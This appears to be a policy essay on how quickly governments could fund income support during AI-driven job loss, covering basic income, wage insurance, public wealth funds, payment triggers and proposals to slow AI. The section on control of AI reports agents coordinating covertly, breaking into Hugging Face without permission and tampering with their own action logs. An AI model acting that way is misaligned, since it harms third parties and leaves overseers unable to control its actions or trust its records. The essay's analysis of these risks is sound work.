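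Leaders of AI companies have made several proposals. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that if AI permanently reduces demand for labor, much of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. He suggested funding it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax (quoted in Knight, 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). Elon Musk predicts a "universal high income" and expects work to become optional within 20 years. Altman said in May that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough, and now favors giving people a share in AI's output.

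### Wage insurance, public funds and shares in AI

Amodei's nearer-term proposals are meant to keep people in work. They include tax breaks for employers that avoid layoffs and *wage insurance*, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paying job (Hogg, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*). An earlier American program for older workers who lost jobs to foreign trade paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, with a total limit of about $10,000. Someone whose pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 a year would have reached that limit after about a year. Wage insurance costs far less than a basic income, but it doesn't help people who find no job at all.

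A public wealth fund would give everyone a claim on AI profits instead of wages. The fund in Sanders's bill would hold about $7 trillion in shares, according to *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026). If it paid out 4 percent a year, a common rate for endowments, each adult would get about $86 a month. A payment of $1,000 a month would require a fund of about $81 trillion, so the shares would have to become almost twelve times as valuable. Shares could rise that much in an economic explosion, but probably not in the first years of mass job loss.

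Korinek and Lockwood see public ownership as insurance. The shares would be worth most if AI replaced labor and revenue from wage taxes fell, and would cost the public little if progress stalled. They prefer that governments build up these holdings early, because seizing existing wealth raises fears of further seizures. They also discuss voluntary promises by AI companies to share exceptional profits, and giving shares directly to individuals.

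Cameron objects that Silicon Valley companies are very different from the industries behind the funds in Norway and Alaska. Oil stays in the ground whoever owns the rights to it, while AI companies depend on investment and on staff who can leave. A compulsory 50 percent transfer could make investors wary of funding the next company. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a public stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue more generally that critics of public stakes overlook the civic benefits.

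Altman has also suggested "universal basic compute," in which each person would receive a share of AI computing capacity to use or sell. The share's value would depend on the price of computing, so if chips became abundant, selling it might pay for very little food or housing.

### Objections to a basic income

Apart from cost, the most common objection is that people would work less. The trials suggest that a few would, but the effect is small, and it matters less as AI takes over more of the work. Korinek and Lockwood cite research concluding that governments should make payments conditional on work only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work, such as social ties, political stability or daily structure. Those benefits may be real, but requiring people to work would help only if there were jobs for them.

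Critics also object to paying people who don't need the money. Supporters reply that the government can recover it through taxes, and that skipping eligibility checks would save time in a crisis. A more serious weakness is that the size of the payment doesn't depend on how much each person has lost. Unemployment insurance and wage insurance do better for people who had good jobs, so a government might want them as well as a basic income.

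Inflation is a serious risk if basic income payments start before output grows. If governments borrowed to fund the payments, people could buy more while the supply of housing and goods stayed the same. Funding them through taxes would limit the increase in demand, but taxes take longer to introduce, so borrowing would start the payments sooner and be more likely to raise prices.

Another worry is that people without wages would depend on whoever set the payment. In 2016, Alaska's governor cut the dividend to about half what the usual formula would have paid. Giving people shares in their own names would protect them better than a payment set by a yearly vote, although a later government could still tax the shares.

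Many countries could not use these financing methods. Mureithi points out that Kenya, India, Nigeria and the Philippines have many workers in customer service and data work that AI could replace. The companies that replaced them might be American or Chinese, with profits and shares largely out of reach of the workers' own governments. A consumption tax on AI services would still raise some money, but much less than a claim on the profits. Togo showed that a poor country can build a payment system in days, but its program spent only about $24 million in its first year, some of it from abroad.

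## What governments could do at each speed of transition

An unprepared government needs roughly 2 to 7 months to get emergency cash to people and 2.5 to 8 years to introduce a permanent basic income. Whether that is soon enough depends mainly on how quickly people lose their pay, and that may happen well after AI becomes capable of doing their work. Even if takeoff lasted only days, large job losses would probably take at least six months. The comparison below therefore uses four speeds of economic change: weeks, months, a few years, and a decade or more.

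### Four speeds compared

Suppose 20 million Americans, about 12 percent of the labor force, eventually lose their jobs to AI at a steady rate. The table shows how many of them would already have lost their jobs when the first payment arrived. The assumed delay is five months for emergency cash and five years for a permanent basic income, both near the middle of the ranges above. A prepared program, with its law, register and payment system already in place, might still take two months because officials would first have to see the job losses in the data.

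| Length of the transition | Jobs lost per month | Prepared payments (2 months) | Emergency cash (5 months) | Permanent basic income (5 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 20 million | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 months | 2.2 million | 22% | 56% | 100% |
| 4 years | 420,000 | 4% | 10% | 100% |
| 15 years | 110,000 | 1% | 3% | 33% |

The one-month case has a precedent in April 2020, when the United States lost about 20 million jobs and the first relief payments arrived the same month. But officials had ordered the business closures themselves, so Congress could pass the relief law before most of the layoffs. AI is unlikely to cause losses that sudden unless many employers have already connected AI agents to their systems and can replace staff with a software update, or a financial panic makes employers all cut jobs at once.

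Losses over months or a few years are more likely after a fast takeoff. The next table shows what an unprepared government could do at each speed.

| Speed of job losses | Steps it could finish in time | Feasible measures | What would probably fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks | None, except payments that existing law already allows | Unemployment benefits and anything prepared beforehand, with emergency cash arriving late | New taxes, new registers, retraining |
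| Months | Noticing, an emergency law, borrowing, first payments | Emergency cash, longer unemployment benefits, tax breaks for employers that keep staff | A permanent income, or any payment that needs a new tax |
| A few years | All the emergency steps, and possibly a permanent law, tax and register by the end | Emergency cash first, then a permanent income with new taxes | Waiting for proof that AI is the cause, or replacing all existing benefits at once |
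| A decade or more | Every step, with time for corrections | Gradual tax reform, wage insurance, a public fund that grows over time | Any reform that needs a crisis to pass |

If job losses take a few years, a permanent income would start late even at the fastest estimate of 2.5 years. By then, more than 60 percent of the people in the four-year example would have lost their jobs. The government would need to provide emergency cash until the permanent income started, and it could afford to do so for longer if it paid only people without work. Giving $2,000 a month to 20 million people would cost $480 billion a year, or about 1.5 percent of GDP, compared with 10.5 percent for giving $1,000 a month to every adult. However, people who still had jobs but earned much less than before would get nothing from the cheaper program.

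### Why a slower transition could be safer

The first argument for a slow transition is that governments need time to learn by trial and error. They find out that a payment is too low or a tax too high only after people have lived with it for a while. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) of Forethought, illustrates the problem by compressing the events of 1925–2025 into ten years. The first atomic bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Because people would think no faster than before, this would be like living through the original century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

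Time during a takeoff may also be more useful than the same amount of time before it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a blog post, tries to make the best case for OpenAI's strategy without fully endorsing it. It gives three reasons: lawmakers usually respond to technology they can already see, safety researchers learn more from very powerful systems than from weak ones, and the public needs practice with AI to use it well and limit its harms. Voters would also have more say in a longer transition, since ten years would include at least two American presidential elections and nine months might include none.

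Slow change would also let workers use their bargaining power while they still have it. Employers and governments have to listen to people whose work they need, because those people can strike or quit. If workers win a legal right to income or a share in AI companies before their labor loses its value, they may keep it afterward.

Powerful groups may also be more willing to share before they know who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the United States and China, for example, should each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the resources available after superintelligence to a 20 percent chance of controlling everything. Once one of them has won, it has no such reason to share.

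Finally, a slow transition gives governments time to tax the gains before a few owners hold most of them. If one company is six months ahead of a rival growing at the same rate, it produces 1.4 times as much as the rival when output doubles every year, and eight times as much when output doubles every two months. A legislature that waited until growth was that fast would have to tax a company with far more money for lawyers and lobbying, and perhaps far better AI advice than the legislature has.

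Slow diffusion alone does not provide all these benefits. If AI capability jumped but the economy adopted it slowly, most people would keep their jobs for a while, but whoever controlled the AI could already have a decisive advantage.

### Why slow losses might get no response

The best argument against relying on a slow transition is that governments often act only in a crisis, and gradual job losses might not look like one. Congress took two weeks to pass relief in 2020, while Britain has needed about 15 years to replace six benefits in ordinary times. If the United States lost 20 million jobs over 15 years, the monthly loss of 110,000 would add about 6 percent to the 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals in a typical month. The losses would take about eight months to equal the error that the Bureau of Labor Statistics found in its job count in 2025.

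Competition from Chinese imports is a precedent. The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2016 that it had eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011. That is at most 17,000 a month, about 1 percent of normal layoffs. The losses were severe in some towns, but the federal program for workers displaced by trade remained small. Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson had earlier found that disability and other general benefits increased much more than trade assistance in the hardest-hit areas.

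AI might get more attention because the educated workers it threatens live in every large city, vote, and have influence. AI is also a major political issue already. But attention does not guarantee agreement on a basic income, and the workers harmed in any one year might seem too few to justify a large new tax.

Income support might therefore be easier to provide if losses were spread over one to four years than over 15. The faster losses would be large enough to force a response, but slow enough for emergency cash to reach most people in time. But Congress might let the payments lapse before agreeing on permanent funding, as it did with the monthly child payments of 2021.

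### When control of AI matters more than cash

A basic income works only if a government can collect taxes and enforce the law. In a very fast takeoff, a company, a small group of officials or the AI itself might become too powerful for the government to do either. People might still receive money, but only for as long as whoever was in control wanted to pay them.

This was one of the main concerns in a September 2026 warning from a group that included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) argues that existing checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink everyone else. Automation would also reduce the number of people whose cooperation a government needs. Today, a leader planning to seize power has to persuade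 soldiers and officials to go along, but automated weapons and offices might simply follow orders.

AI systems could also escape control without anyone planning it. In the summer of 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests. Instead they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

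Chan and colleagues estimate that full automation of AI research could make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A law that then took a year to pass would arrive after ten years' worth of progress at today's pace. The estimate assumes that no other bottleneck appears and that the returns to research stay between 1.2 and 1.9, the range of central estimates from three areas of AI research. It is not independent of the evidence discussed earlier, because Davidson, Eth and Korinek are coauthors.

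Under one proposal, governments would require companies to report how much of their research is done by AI and how fast algorithms are improving. Independent auditors could work inside the companies, as federal inspectors do at American nuclear plants. Governments would also need safeguards on their own use of AI, such as a requirement that the systems follow the law even when an official tells them not to. Such safeguards can take years to establish, so in a takeoff of weeks they would help only if they already existed.

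Income support still matters in this situation, because people who have lost their pay may be more willing to accept a leader who promises them money in exchange for their rights. But even a perfect payment system would not solve a country's main problem, which is controlling its most capable AI.

### Using AI to speed up government

Advanced AI might make government lead time more important, but it might also shorten it. It could search payroll records for unusual job losses, draft laws and estimate their costs, write the payment software, and answer applicants' questions at any hour. MacAskill and Moorhouse also hope for AI advisers that warn politicians about a policy's likely effects before they adopt it.

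The table shows roughly how much this could help if AI cuts the time for noticing and for building the tax and payment systems by three quarters but cannot make legislators agree any sooner.

| Step toward a permanent basic income | Without advanced AI | With advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 6 months to 2 years | 6 weeks to 6 months |
| Legislating | 1–4 years | 1–4 years |
| Tax, register and payment system | 1–2 years | 3–6 months |
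| Total | 2.5–8 years | 1.4–5 years |

Passing laws would then take most of the remaining time. AI could help opponents find a compromise, but it could just as easily write better arguments and thousands of amendments for each side. Courts would also need time to hear challenges, as they did with Alaska's first dividend law.

Governments may not be able to use the best AI when they need it. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that American and British civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. They recommend changing security and purchasing rules and training staff in advance. During a takeoff, governments could wait even longer for access if a company kept its best system for its own research. An agency that depended on one company's AI to pay people would also find it harder to regulate that company.

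### The case for preparing early

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that governments cannot leave several kinds of problem for a superintelligence to solve. They accept that some work can wait. For example, there is little point in spending more on manual searches for new drugs if AI will soon do the searching much better. But they disagree with the many people who expect superintelligence and think that the only urgent task is to make it safe, so that it could then solve everything else.

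Some problems would arrive before AI was capable or trustworthy enough to help solve them. For example, a group could use moderately advanced AI to seize power, and would then control the superintelligence that came later. Some solutions are available only for a limited time, such as an agreement to share power before anyone knows who will have it. Others take years, including treaties, training and replacing officials who serve multi-year terms.

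MacAskill and Moorhouse think an intelligence explosion this century is more likely than not, and in 2025 they considered it quite possible that one would start before 2035. They argue that much of the preparation costs little if it proves unnecessary and is enormously valuable if an explosion happens. This argument is convincing for a payment register, which a government could also use after a hurricane or in a recession, but less so for a large new tax or a compulsory transfer of shares, which have substantial costs even if AI progress slows. A government could build the register now and write the tax law in detail without putting the tax into effect yet.

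Smith doubts that the debate should focus on an intelligence explosion. In November 2026, he complained that nearly every AI safety discussion he heard in San Francisco was about whether recursive self-improvement was near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. He expects godlike AI by 2040 either way, so settling that dispute would not remove the need to prepare.

If AI could do most paid work by 2040, people would need income from something other than work, however AI had reached that level. But the speed of the transition determines which kind of income support a government should set up first. Thirteen years would be enough for every step toward a permanent basic income, whereas an intelligence explosion in 2027 would leave time for little more than emergency payments. A government that can't tell which to expect should start with measures that would help in both cases.

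### Payments that start automatically

A legislature can remove most of the political delay by deciding in advance when payments will begin. American unemployment insurance already does this to some extent. When unemployment in a state passes a set level, a program called Extended Benefits adds 13 or 20 weeks of payments without a new law.

In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a similar rule for cash. The government would pay households whenever the three-month average of the unemployment rate rose at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months. The rule was meant for recessions, so it works better for sudden job losses than for gradual ones. Suppose half of the people in the earlier example stayed unemployed and the rest found other work:

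- If the losses took four years, unemployment would rise by about 1.5 points a year and payments would start after about six months.
- If they took 15 years, it would rise by about 0.4 points a year. The rule would never start payments, even though unemployment would end up almost 6 points higher.

A law for AI would therefore also need a fixed threshold. For example, payments could begin once the share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job fell a set number of percentage points below its 2026 level. That measure would also reflect people who had stopped looking for work, whom the unemployment rate leaves out. An ordinary recession might trigger the payments too, but many people would also need help then. The payments could end automatically when employment recovered.

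Governments could instead use AI companies' revenue as the trigger, which would determine both when to act and where the money would come from. Suppose a law took 20 percent of all AI revenue above 1 percent of GDP. If that revenue reached 5 percent of today's GDP, the tax would raise about $250 billion a year, or $77 a month for each adult. Paying every adult $1,000 a month would require AI revenue of more than half of today's GDP.

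Revenue could also stay low while many people lost their jobs. If an AI that cost $5,000 a year replaced a worker paid $60,000, the lost wages would be twelve times the new revenue. A company that used its best AI only for its own research would earn nothing from it directly. A better design might use job losses to trigger the payments, which the government would fund by borrowing, and rising AI revenue to trigger the tax later.

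Both triggers respond only after the economy has begun to change. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on an earlier sign that an intelligence explosion has started, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. When that sign appeared, officials could open registration and test the payment system before anyone lost a job. It would need independent measurement, however. Anthropic's figure of 26 percent for August relied on its own models, and a company might classify its work differently if passing 50 percent had legal consequences.

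A later legislature can also repeal automatic rules, or a governor can override them, as Alaska's governor did in 2016. Still, repealing a payment people expect is usually harder politically than never creating one.

### Slowing AI development

The other way to close the gap is to slow AI down until governments can catch up. In October 2025, scientists, celebrities and religious leaders signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it was reliably safe and controllable (Nolan 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*). By the following summer, many people in the industry wanted at least the option of slowing down, and more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

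The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* (2026). It did not ask for an immediate pause. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. Altman said after the Hugging Face break-in that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The prisoner's dilemma is that each company might prefer that all of them slow down but fears being the only one to do so.

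Chan and colleagues suggest that a government could enforce a slowdown by limiting how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period, setting safety conditions for further development, and creating procedures for stopping particular research jobs in data centers. They also want research into how countries could check that others are keeping an agreement.

Congress has produced many AI proposals but no law. Eleven AI bills got through House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate had no timetable for votes on its main AI bills, including Kennedy's proposal for a way to shut down dangerous AI and Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). That same week, Americans for Responsible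 Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups urged senators to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards.

The proposals had become stronger by December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
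- The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the government to limit how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to controlling the speed of a takeoff, but most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it became law. Even if that happened in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028. By then, AI could be completing research projects that take people months, according to an extrapolation that Chan and colleagues call tentative. Requiring approval before release would also do little to slow a company that used a new model only internally.

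States might act sooner. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that California legislators introduced bills on recursive self-improvement in December. But a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would for three years override state rules on developing AI models. A lack of public support does not seem to be the obstacle. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, though not all of them would necessarily support a pause.

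Opponents of a slowdown have serious arguments. A country that paused alone for long could quickly lose its lead, since Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models are only four months behind the best closed ones. Delay would also postpone medical treatments and other benefits. And a government could abuse the power to slow AI, for example by restricting every company except one it favored. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) also argues that the Sanders bill is too broad because it would cover existing AI.

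A pause might also make the later takeoff faster. If companies kept buying chips during a one-year pause, about 2.6 times as much AI computing power would be available for better algorithms when it ended, a buildup known as a hardware overhang. For this reason, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* suggests that moving quickly now could make the takeoff more gradual. MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention starting the intelligence explosion earlier as one way to lower its peak speed. A commenter on the blog post objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Speeding up now would also leave governments less time to prepare. Limiting the growth of both chips and capabilities would avoid much of the overhang, but it would require far more international cooperation than a pause on training.

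The value of a slowdown for income support would depend on its length and on how governments used it. Six months could be enough to pass an emergency payments law and build a basic register, but not to introduce a new national tax. If a government did nothing in those six months, AI development would resume with about 60 percent more computing power and workers would be no better protected.
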